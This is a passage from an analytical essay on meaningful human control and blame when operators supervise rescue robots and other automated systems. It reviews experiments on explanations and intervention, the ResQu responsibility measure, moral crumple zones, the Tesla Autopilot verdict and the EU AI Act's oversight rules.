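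The more surprising null result concerns meaningful human control, which consequence explanations were supposed to increase. Verhagen and colleagues scored it from five parts, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

- how much control the participant felt they had, including whether they felt rushed or uncomfortable
- how well they knew the situation
- how well they understood the robot's behaviour
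- how often they handled its allocations correctly, judged mainly by the limit of 4.2
- how well they understood their moral responsibility

The final score was the lowest of the five, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. This makes sense for a safety measure, but it can hide an improvement. If someone gets better at intervening but still understands the robot poorly, the score stays the same.

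Something like this may have happened. Handling the robot's allocations was the weakest part in 4% of cases with consequence explanations, compared with 10% with feature contributions and 16% with the bare statement. But people's sense of control was the weakest part in 24% of cases with consequence explanations, compared with about 16% in the other two groups. Verhagen and colleagues think that taking back more decisions put people under more mental strain, and that training would help. These percentages represent very few cases, though, and the drop from 16% to 4% is a drop from eight cases to two.

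### The robot's autonomy made more difference

The robot's autonomy affected more of the measures than the explanations did. With the more autonomous robot, participants agreed less with the allocations, both in what they said and in what they did. They also trusted its morals less, rating it 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.8 for the less autonomous robot, but they did not trust its abilities significantly less. Their average control score was 47%, compared with 51% with the less autonomous robot. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that designers should involve people more.

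Part of this result follows from the study's design. The more autonomous robot kept decisions up to a sensitivity of 5.0, so participants had more sensitive decisions to object to. They could also miss an intervention, by the researchers' standard, only with this robot, because the other never kept a decision above 3.5. That would lower the more autonomous robot's control score even if people supervised both robots with equal care.

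The evidence that people prefer more involvement is also weaker than it first appears. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the robots, although one passed on nearly four times as many decisions as the other. Of those who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. So fewer than a third of all participants both noticed the difference and preferred more involvement. Almost half did not notice the difference, which is perhaps more worrying, because an operator who does not realise how much a robot is deciding can hardly supervise it well.

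### Why might consequences work?

Verhagen and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that people can foresee more, which helps them meet the epistemic condition. The second is that the message reminds people of their forward-looking responsibility, the duty to make sure things turn out well, as opposed to blame after they turn out badly.

Both are plausible, but the experiment did not test either directly. The researchers paused the simulation to ask participants what they knew, such as how many minutes were left or which features made it safe to send in firefighters. They did not ask what participants thought would happen to the victim or the crew, so it is hard to tell whether people given consequence explanations foresaw more or were just more alarmed by the mention of death and injury.

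The interviews give some support to the second explanation. When explaining why they had taken decisions back, participants in the consequence group mentioned human control and responsibility five times, while those given the bare statement never did. But the group given feature contributions mentioned it four times, and took back far fewer decisions than the consequence group. If a sense of responsibility explained the difference, one would expect a bigger gap in mentions between those two groups. One participant in the consequence group said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions", a reason based on the sensitivity score, which everyone could see.

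The researchers also suggest that consequence explanations better satisfy the control condition. This seems doubtful, since participants in all three groups had the same power to take decisions back. The researchers could reasonably say that people are more likely to use a power when they understand what is at stake, but that is a point about knowledge or motivation rather than control.

A simpler explanation is that only the consequence message was about the choice itself. The feature contributions explained only the sensitivity score, which does not favour either option. People may take a decision back from the robot more readily once they have some idea how they would make it. If so, a good explanation of reasons might work equally well, because it would also be about the choice. An experiment could check this by adding a group that reads the strongest reasons for and against each option,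 with no mention of outcomes beyond what those reasons require.

### More intervention or better intervention?

Consequence explanations help operators only if they lead to interventions in the right cases. By the researchers' own standard, there is some evidence that they do. With the more autonomous robot, the extra interventions were mostly at sensitivity levels above 4.1, almost exactly where people in the earlier survey became uncomfortable with a robot deciding. As far as the paper shows, nobody told participants about that limit. However, people with consequence explanations also took back more decisions at most lower levels, and the researchers classed those interventions as inefficient.

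The standard is also open to question. Verhagen and colleagues admit that there is no objective truth about when a person should take over a moral decision, and that their limit of 4.2 is subjective, since it reflects how comfortable 54 people said they would feel. A limit based on comfort might be right if the aim is for people to make the decisions that matter most to other people, but it would be wrong if the aim is to save as many victims as possible, because people could be uncomfortable with a robot that does the job better than they do.

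The experiment found no significant difference between the explanations in how many victims were saved, but the task left little room for a large one. Every team rescued at least 82% of the victims, and most rescued them all, because the researchers had designed the task to be achievable. Firefighters also turned back whenever someone sent them into conditions that were too dangerous, so a bad decision did less harm than it would in a real fire. Participants had few errors to correct because the robots already followed the guidelines. A better test would include a robot that is sometimes wrong, and would count how often operators overrule its wrong decisions and leave its correct decisions in place.

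This also weakens the researchers' suggestion that consequence explanations improve trust calibration, meaning that people trust a robot as much as it deserves. Someone who takes decisions back from a competent robot is not obviously trusting it more accurately. They may believe that a person should make such decisions however competent the robot is, which is a respectable moral view but has little to do with calibration.

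Another problem is that the researchers wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment. They had built the simulation, so they knew, for example, that putting out a fire first could bring down iron that blocked the exit, and that evacuating first could let the fire spread. A robot in a real building, such as the mapping robot that Verhagen developed afterwards, would have to forecast such outcomes. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to consequences chosen by someone with inside knowledge. If a robot failed to predict the falling iron, the same kind of message could give an operator false confidence in putting out the fire first.

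The choice and wording of consequences can also push people towards one option. "The victim may die" and "the victim has a small chance of surviving until the fire is out" could describe the same situation, but an operator would probably react to them differently. Verhagen and colleagues listed good and bad outcomes for both options, which should reduce this problem but not remove it, because someone still has to decide which outcomes to include and how strongly to word them.

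It is also unclear how far the results apply to professionals. Nearly all the participants were under 35 and most had a master's degree. Verhagen acknowledges that the experiment used laypeople, simplified robots and a simulation, and that real teams may contain several people and machines. Team size matters less for Rotterdam, where one operator currently controls one robot. An experienced fire commander already knows that heat can injure a crew and that a victim left behind may die. Being told this may add very little, or it may still be a useful reminder when they are busy.

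### What the experiment shows about blame

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people "take on greater moral responsibility" when robots explain consequences. Their evidence is that people took back more decisions. This counts as taking on responsibility in the sense of accepting a task, but it does not show that participants blamed themselves more or the robot less, which is what matters for the worry about shifting blame.

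The researchers did ask about this. Participants separately rated, from 1 to 7, their own responsibility and the robot's for bad outcomes, such as losing victims or putting firefighters at risk. The researchers averaged the two ratings to score how well each participant understood their moral responsibility.

Taken literally, this average gives a lower score to an operator who holds only themselves responsible, as the researchers want, than to one who holds the robot equally responsible. The first operator answers 7 and 1 and gets 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, while the second answers 7 and 7 and gets a perfect 1. Because the score for meaningful human control is the lowest of its five parts, the first operator could never score above 50% on it, however well they supervised the robot.

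The researchers could have avoided this by reversing the answer about the robot, so that 1 counts as 7. They don't report doing so in the description of the measure or in the appendix with the questions, but they may have done it anyway. They don't report reversing any answers in the survey of felt control either, yet five of its seven statements are negative, such as having felt time pressure, and averaging these with the positive ones would make little sense without reversal.

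The paper doesn't report separate results for the two questions, only the combined control score and how often each part was the weakest. Blame for the robot could therefore have risen or fallen under consequence explanations without anyone noticing.

The responsibility scale comes from *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), in which people made ethical decisions with either a human or an AI expert, in search and rescue and in defence. Participants held the AI less responsible than the human expert, and held its programmers and sellers partly responsible instead. The separate answers matter because an average over everyone involved would have hidden this pattern.

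Another limitation is that most participants rated responsibility for bad outcomes that had not happened, because they had just rescued every victim. People might answer differently after a death.

The 2025 experiment therefore provides evidence about intervention but not about blame. Participants gave the two ratings separately, so Verhagen and colleagues could still compare them across the three explanation groups without a new experiment.

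## The view that real choice matters more than explanation

In the firefighting experiment, every participant could take a decision back from the robot, whichever explanation they read. A rival view holds that this power matters more than anything on the screen, because people take responsibility for an outcome when their own decision can change it. On this view, no explanation can make up for the lack of a choice.

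Faas and colleagues come close to defending this view, though few people would defend it without qualification. They start from a dilemma for designers, who can prevent crashes by blocking an operator's dangerous options. But an operator who can only do what the machine allows contributes less to the outcome and so may not be responsible for it. That would defeat part of the purpose of employing an operator, which is to have a responsible person.

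How responsible operators feel also matters in practice because, according to *Rethinking personhood and agency*, people are often more willing to tolerate harm when they attribute it to another agent and feel less responsible themselves.

### One button or six

Participants in the drone experiment watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying itself. Ten seconds before the end of each video, a sound signaled a problem, such as bad weather, a broken camera or a nearby obstacle, and the display highlighted the relevant sensor readings. Participants then had seven seconds to choose whether the drone should fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land somewhere else.

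A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of these actions available, depending on the participant's group, and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the first nine situations, the action that would save the drone was always available, so participants with a single action just had to press it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, because the researchers wanted everyone to experience at least one before answering questions about responsibility.

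People with only one action available made the best and fastest decisions and felt least responsible for the final crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy or felt responsibility, so two options were apparently enough to make people feel responsible.

The abstract reports no change in the AI's responsibility ratings, but the results section gives a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions (H = 11.35, p < 0.01). The same test, which compares how the groups' ratings rank, gave H = 98.87 for people's own responsibility, so any effect on the AI's rating was much weaker. The wording of the results also leaves the direction of that effect unclear.

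*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports more results from the same experiment. People given only one action felt less autonomous than everyone else, and found the task less meaningful than people given two or six actions did. Both gaps grew over the ten rounds, even though people used the system for only about ten minutes, whereas a real operator might use one for years.

The researchers did not vary the explanations, so the experiment does not show that explanations are useless. Every group saw the same sensor readings and got the same kind of feedback after each round, including the cause of any crash. A different explanation might have made people who had only one available action feel more responsible. However, these people also gave lower ratings for how well they understood the crash and could have foreseen it, even though they had watched the same video. Perhaps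 they had little reason to study the readings when there was only one button to press.

The final crash complicates this view because no action could have prevented it. People with several options felt responsible for something they could not have changed, so their choice only had to seem to matter. Faas and colleagues warn designers against pseudo-choices, which make operators feel in charge without giving them real influence. Everyone in the experiment had one such choice, which was to reject all the available actions. They hardly ever used it (the paper gives both 44 and 50 times, out of about 2,800 decisions).

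### Measuring the operator's contribution

If people can feel responsible without having any influence, it would help to measure the influence directly. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to do this. They measure causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to outcomes, and not moral responsibility. Imagine someone who knows everything the machine sensed, concluded and chose. If this person can still not predict what will happen, the remaining uncertainty must come from the operator. The measure is that remaining uncertainty as a share of the total:

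Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally carried out, Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's readings, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The bar means "given". H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which is −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities p of the possible results. If the machine only sorts cases into two kinds and the operator has the last word, the formula becomes

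Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

where Y is the machine's classification and X is the operator's choice.

For example, suppose a fire robot plans to send firefighters in for half of the victims it finds and to keep them out for the other half. The operator reverses one plan in ten, equally often in each direction. The final decisions are then also split evenly, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the robot's plan can predict the final decision nine times out of ten, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. The operator's causal responsibility is therefore 0.47. Other operators of the same robot would get these values:

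| Share of plans the operator reverses | Causal responsibility |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| All | 0 |

The last two rows look odd. An operator who tosses a coin for every victim gets the maximum score because the coin has nothing to do with the robot's plan. An operator who reverses every plan changes the outcome of every rescue but gets zero, because anyone who knew the plan could predict the result. So the score reflects how independent the operator is of the machine, not how much power the operator has or how well they use it. It is also an average over many cases, so it cannot be used to determine who caused a particular death.

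A sensible operator can also score zero. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied a cheese factory where an alarm tells the operator that a milk container is empty and needs cleaning. If the alarm is false, cleaning ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can go and look first, but if the container really is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

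The alarm is right 99.975% of the time. The operator's own memory of which containers are full is right about 90% of the time. If the operator remembers filling the container, there is still only a 0.22% chance that it contains milk. Cleaning it then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, and checking it about 748. A rational operator therefore always obeys the alarm, H(X | Y) is zero, and so is the operator's causal responsibility. (Most of the colleagues whom the researchers asked still held the operator fully responsible for a ruined batch.)

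Douer and Meyer expect this to become common as machines improve. They compare how well the machine and the operator can distinguish two kinds of case, such as a target and something that only resembles one. Once the machine is more than twice as good at this, a rational operator's share falls below 20%. If timing is ignored, the result in their model is the same whether the operator has to approve each action or only has the power to stop it. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be futile.

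The operator's share is higher when their values differ from the designers'. If the machine is three times as good as the operator, the share is below 10% when the operator and designers value the outcomes similarly, but 40% to 50% when their thresholds for acting differ by a factor of more than ten. A fire commander who cares much more about the crew's safety than the robot's designers did would therefore still have something to contribute, however good the robot's sensors were.

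### Do people behave as the model predicts?

The model assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students who played quality inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective, aided by a machine's red or green light. Half had an easy version of the task, which made them good inspectors, and half had a hard one. Everyone worked with both a good machine and a weak one.

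| Inspector | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when weak inspectors worked with a good machine. These inspectors overestimated themselves and contributed far more than they should have. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. A second experiment with 30 students found nearly the same share, 43%. More human influence therefore does not always improve results, and a designer who maximised the measure could end up with more mistakes.

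The students' sense of how much they contributed rose and fell with their measured share, which supports the idea that felt responsibility depends on real influence. But their opinion of the machine mattered more to that sense than their actual contribution did. They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether a human aided by the system remains responsible for the classification. The average was 5.9 for the weak machine. For the good machine, it was 5.0 among good inspectors and 4.3 among weak inspectors, so even students whose contribution was small agreed slightly, on average, that the human remained responsible.

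### Three ways to share out patients

Sorting rectangles involves no moral choice. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, studied a task that does. Seven health professionals assigned simulated patients to intensive care, a ward or their homes during a pandemic, with too few beds and little time. Each worked with a software agent under three arrangements:

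- The agent gave advice and the professional made every decision.
- The agent divided the patients between them, and the professional could change the division.
- The agent made every decision, following values that the professional had given it in a questionnaire, and the professional could only watch.

The agent offered explanations in all three arrangements. When asked whether they felt responsible for the patients' well-being, the professionals gave an average rating of 4.58 out of 5 under the first arrangement and 4.16 under the second. They felt least responsible under the third, and all of them disliked being unable to overrule the agent.

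The explanations did little to change this, mainly because people rarely read them. One professional watching the agent decide said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". They all still called the explanations useful afterwards.

Seven people are too few to establish much, and one of them missed the second arrangement because of a technical problem. Everyone also went through the arrangements in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. Still, the results fit those of the drone experiment, and these participants had relevant experience.

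The third arrangement also complicates this view, because it did give the professionals some influence. The agent gave each patient 1, 2 or 3 points for the severity of their symptoms, then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each priority the professional had set in a questionnaire, such as favouring patients with children. Patients with 2.5 points or more qualified for intensive care. If two of those priorities favoured a patient with average symptoms, their score would rise from 2 to 2.5, moving them from the ward to intensive care. The professionals' answers could therefore determine who got the best treatment, yet none of them felt the questionnaire gave them control. A choice apparently has to take effect soon, or at least visibly, before people feel in charge.

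### Explaining a choice made earlier

Van der Waa and colleagues suggested that an agent could make up for such a delay by explaining what the person's earlier instructions will lead to. Zhang tested this in a 2022 master's thesis at Delft, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*. Participants played the leader of a rescue team. They ranked five characteristics of victims, such as age, vital signs and distance, then watched a robot rescue victims in the resulting order and could not overrule it.

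Half of the 34 participants also saw explanations. The robot announced which victim it would rescue next under the leader's ranking, and whom it would have chosen if the ranking had been different. (Zhang calls the first part "consequential", but it concerns what the robot will do, not what may happen to the victims.)

People who saw the explanations knew more about the situation, averaging 41 out of 100 against 30 for the others, and were better at predicting what would happen next. But they did not feel more in control. The two groups averaged 3.10 and 3.12 out of 5 on a scale that also included feeling responsible for the victims. Six participants complained that they had too little part in the task, and one objected specifically to being unable to override the robot's choice of victim.

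This is the most direct evidence that an explanation does not make up for a missing choice, since Zhang varied the explanations while nobody could intervene. It is not conclusive. With 17 people in each group, the true effect could be an improvement of about 0.4 points. Four participants said they sometimes missed information, because Zhang had sped up the task to make it harder. People who knew more about the situation also tended to feel more in control, so a clearer explanation or a slower robot might have had an effect.

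### A choice the operator does not understand

Those who favour explanation can accept nearly all of this, since they need not claim that an explanation replaces a takeover button. They reply that a choice people do not understand is not a real choice, just as Herbert's choice about April was arbitrary until he knew why the software had marked her down.

In the triage study, when the agent only gave advice, the professionals had complete freedom to decide and felt both responsible and in control. Yet many of them changed their minds when the advice differed from their own opinion. They thought it represented what doctors generally decide, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". Van der Waa and colleagues had actually based the advice on the answers of ten non-experts. An explanation that named this source might have changed the professionals' decisions, and it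 would probably not have made them feel less in control.

An AI can also influence people who remain free to ignore it. Faas and colleagues cite Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, as evidence that an AI's behaviour heavily influences what people decide in morally difficult situations. If so, the number of options someone had is a poor guide to how freely they chose.

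The drone experiment points the same way. The estimates in *Give Me a Choice* imply that people with two actions chose correctly only about half the time in the first round, which is no better than tossing a coin. By the fifth round they were right about 70% of the time. The feedback on earlier crashes may have taught them what to look for, though the fifth situation may also simply have been easier. (The coin is a slightly unfair comparison, because the researchers had picked a wrong action that many people found tempting.)

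An explanation can turn an empty choice into a real one. In the cheese factory, checking a container is worthwhile only if the chance that it still holds milk is above about 13%, and nothing the operator remembers raises the chance that high. But in one scenario that Douer and colleagues showed to the staff, the shift manager had filled the container half an hour before the alarm, and a full container lasts four hours on average. If the alarm had also displayed the time of the last filling, checking could well have been sensible, and the operator would have had a reason to disobey the alarm.

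The general ResQu formula might still give this operator no credit. If the machine recorded the filling time, it counts as the machine's information, and a perfectly informed observer could predict what a rational operator would do with it. This seems a good reason not to use the measure as a test of moral responsibility. Someone who understands what the machine has found, sees that the alarm is probably false and saves the milk surely deserves praise, even if the action was predictable.

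Faas and colleagues recommend that designers support the operator's understanding as well as their causal contribution. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a NATO research group for the idea that meaningful control requires an informed choice and enough time to make it. Time may be harder to provide. An operator with seven seconds can use a takeover button but probably cannot read the reasons for and against using it.

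The remaining disagreement is about whether operators usually lack real choice or understanding, and the existing experiments are poorly suited to settling it. The firefighting experiment varied the explanations but not the power to intervene, and the drone experiment did the reverse. A better experiment would give people either one action or several, with or without the reasons for and against each. If choice matters more, the reasons should make almost no difference to people with one action. If understanding matters as much, people given several actions but no reasons should feel responsible but choose badly.

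## The objection that the operator becomes the scapegoat

Most of the research so far assumes that operators should feel responsible and should not blame the robot. A critic can object to this aim because the operator often has the least power of anyone involved. Other people built the robot, set the threshold at which it hands a decision to a human, and decided how many messages one person should monitor. An explanation that keeps blame off the machine may also keep it off those people and leave it with the operator.

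The drone experiment makes this more worrying, because participants with several options felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. An operator who feels this way after a real death may accept blame that belongs to others. Elish warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person protects the machine, or at least its reputation.

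One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 en route from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots had to fly the plane themselves, without the computer's usual protection against a stall. One of them wrongly pulled the nose up, and a stall warning sounded. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

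The French investigators listed poor feedback from the plane's systems and insufficient training among the causes, along with the crew's responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. A typical report didn't mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard this autopilot had not malfunctioned, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed. A fire robot that hands over its decisions on time could pass a similar test.

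The pilots made serious mistakes, and Elish does not deny it. She also accepts that operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, investigators had spent months studying the causes and had found fault with the manufacturer. The technicians also could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain.

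A robot that explains consequences takes this defence away from its operator, who can no longer say that there was no warning.

### The explanation as evidence

Suppose the operator in the burning building leaves the decision with the robot, the firefighters stay out, and the victim dies. The robot's log might contain these two lines:

> 14:02:10 Message displayed: If firefighters stay out, they are safe, but the victim may die.
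>
> 14:02:40 No response from operator. Firefighters stay out.

A lawyer for the maker could present this as proof that the operator met the epistemic condition. The lawyer could argue that the operator knew what was at stake, could have taken back the decision, and did nothing.

If the operator had sent the crew in and a firefighter had suffered burns, the lawyer could have quoted the other half of the same message, which warned that the heat might injure the crew. A good consequence explanation lists the bad outcomes of both options, so the log will contain a warning against whatever the operator does. Such a warning is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, but a jury that sees only that line may not realize this.

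The log also proves only that the message was on the screen. The operator may have been reading another message or may have pressed a takeover button that did not respond.

No one seems to have documented a case yet of someone using a robot's explanation against its operator. Flight 447 comes close, because the crew failed to act properly on the stall alarms. But a list of the alarms alone would be misleading, because some sounded just as a pilot was doing the right thing.

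A fuller log could protect the operator by showing that three messages arrived at once, or that the forecast left out the iron that later blocked the exit. So the objection is really to logs that record the warning but not the conditions in which the operator received it, especially if only the maker can read them.

### How onlookers divide the blame

Elish relies on a few accidents and their press coverage. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested a similar idea with experiments. In the first, 786 people in the United States read about a car with a main driver and a standby driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's errors. Either could be a human or a machine. In one story the main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the standby driver failed to swerve, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how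 much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings were similar, so the researchers combined them.

| Main driver | Standby driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of standby driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The case in the third row is the closest to that of a robot and its operator. Both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, but the human scored 73 and the machine 57. A second experiment with 779 people found a similar gap, 70 to 60.

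The human on standby got about the same rating whether the main driver was a machine or another human, so the human did not absorb the machine's blame, and this is not quite a moral crumple zone. People were easier on the machine when a human shared the mistake, which may reduce the pressure on its maker to improve it. Awad and colleagues worried that this leniency would lead juries to let manufacturers off too lightly, and suggested that governments might have to set safety standards themselves.

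The gap disappeared when only one driver made a mistake. A human on standby who wrongly took over from a machine, and killed a pedestrian by doing so, got a rating of 87, while the machine got 16. Operators who expect this have a reason to leave the robot alone, because failing to correct its mistake would bring them a rating of only 73. That would work against any explanation designed to make them intervene. (The two stories differ in more than the operator's choice, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

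The gap may also matter less in a rescue. In a third experiment, with 973 people, the drivers had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Ratings of the drivers who stayed on course and hit five were only about 37 to 42, with no significant difference between human and machine drivers. The burning building is more like this dilemma than like a plain error, because someone is at risk whatever the operator does. The gap would probably return if both the robot and the operator had overlooked something obvious, such as a broken sensor.

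### A jury divides the fault

A Florida case shows how a jury divided responsibility for a real crash. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, through a Key Largo intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and another $200 million as punishment. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that the judge had refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it.

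The case is now before an appeals court. In November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The Washington Legal Foundation objects to punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible (2026, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

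If the verdict stands, it weakens the idea that blaming the supervisor protects the manufacturer. The jury held McGee mainly responsible and still made Tesla pay, whereas Awad and colleagues had feared that juries would absolve the manufacturer. But this is one verdict about a private driver. An operator at work also has an employer, and this jury did not have to consider an employer's share of the responsibility.

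Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video, mentioned in the court's pretrial opinion, which stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". This phrase describes a moral crumple zone. A company that advertises a fire robot as able to handle rescues alone should likewise find it harder to blame an operator for believing the claim.

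### Blaming a robot and reporting a fault

An operator who says "It was the robot's fault" may mean that the robot deserves resentment or punishment, or only that the heat sensor read too high. Awad and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own ratings. People may blame a car as they would blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes, without thinking that anyone deserves punishment.

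A fire brigade should never discourage its operators from reporting a robot's fault, though it might reasonably discourage them from resenting the robot. The operator may be the only person who sees a sensor fail, and the next crew will depend on the same sensor. If reporting a fault sounds like making an excuse, operators may not report it, and the record will then contain only their own mistakes.

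Developers also need these reports. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish people who correct individual outputs as they appear from developers who look for patterns and redesign the system. They suggest that a compliance officer could monitor communication between the two groups. If the brigade trained its operators never to fault the machine, they would have little to tell the developers.

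Researchers could make the same mistake with a questionnaire. An operator who rates the robot's responsibility at 6 out of 7 after a sensor failure may be accurately reporting a fault rather than trying to shift blame. Asking separately whether anything went wrong with the robot would help tell the two apart.

A fault report can be useful even when nothing has broken. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, another of Elish's cases, the operators had no direct display of the cooling water in one part of the system. They had to infer it from a different tank, which misled them because it stayed full. The display was badly designed rather than broken. The fire robot's formula similarly works as intended when it leaves out the crew's exhaustion, so a report form should have room for "worked as designed, but the design left something out".

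Such reports trace failures to people other than the operator. The maker is responsible for a sensor that was bad from the start, and the brigade is responsible for one that nobody maintained. At Three Mile Island, the managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and chose to keep the reactor running.

But reporting a fault does not clear the operator of blame. An operator who knew the sensor was unreliable and let the robot's decision stand may well be to blame, even though the sensor still needs replacing.

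### What an operator needs before they can answer for a decision

Gaube and colleagues think oversight works only if someone has deliberately given a person the job, trained them, and provided enough time and resources. The person must be able to recognise when to act, and must also have enough control to do it. Otherwise the arrangement gives them responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Applied to the burning building, these requirements look roughly like this:

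| Requirement | What the operator needs | Who can provide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | The stakes, the readings and the robot's known weaknesses | Maker and brigade |
| Power to act | A working takeover button and a crew within reach | Maker and brigade |
| Time | Long enough to read and decide before the robot acts | Maker, through the robot's delay; brigade, through workload |
| A suitable role | A clear assignment, training and no conflicting duties | Brigade |

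The operator can meet almost none of these requirements alone. If one is not met, the maker and the brigade are usually the people to question first.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* goes further and argues that people who set an AI agent's rules in advance must answer for what it does even if they are not to blame, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This holds only if they actually performed that role and didn't just have the title. In the fire brigade, it probably applies more to the person who set the limit at 5.0 than to an operator who started a shift with the limit already in place.

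### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act would make part of this a legal duty. Gaube and colleagues summarise it as requiring people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them.

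None of these duties applies yet. The first were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

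The July amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main system, so many robots will come under different rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment sets a deadline of August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

Makers of AI systems in general, and the organisations using them, already have a weaker duty to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate them, though they need not guarantee any particular level. Even this duty does not seem to cover high-risk machinery. So for now, a fire robot's operator cannot rely on Article 14 for a usable screen or enough time to read it.

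### Matching responsibility to control

Those who want explanations to keep blame off the robot can accept most of this criticism. The aim is defensible if it means that operators should answer for what they could know and change. It is not defensible if it means, as the 2025 firefighting paper puts it, that they are responsible for all outcomes. The maker and the brigade should also state their own shares before an accident, perhaps like this:

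- The maker answers for the sensors, the formula and anything missing from the forecasts.
- The brigade answers for the limit, the training and the number of messages one person has to handle.
- The operator answers for how they used the information and time they had.

It seems better to divide duties in advance than to divide blame by percentages, which no one could set fairly even with the ResQu measure. A jury can still assign shares of blame afterwards, when it knows what went wrong.

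There is a real danger that the maker will write itself a very small share of the responsibility, which is a good reason to have a regulator or the operators' union check the wording. The statement should also be kept where an inquiry will find it, preferably in the same log as the warnings, along with the time allowed for each decision and whatever else was on the screen.

In some rescues, the operator will inevitably have too little time to intervene. For these cases, the brigade should decide in advance what the robot will do, and the commander who approved that policy should answer for it. Assigning an operator just to take the blame would not make the rescue safer.

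## Do explanations make operators intervene when they should?

Explaining the cause of a failure helps people work out what is wrong with a robot. It is much less certain that explanations help operators overrule a robot at the right moments. Few experiments have used a robot that was sometimes wrong and counted both the mistakes people caught and the good decisions they overturned. In some of the other experiments, explanations made people follow the robot more, which was useful only because the robot was right.

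### Counting good and bad interventions

An operator can leave a decision they should have taken back, or take back one they could have left. In their 2024 paper, Verhagen and colleagues suggest sorting operators' responses with signal detection theory, a standard way of measuring how well people pick out the cases that matter. Their scheme covers the decisions that a robot keeps for itself:

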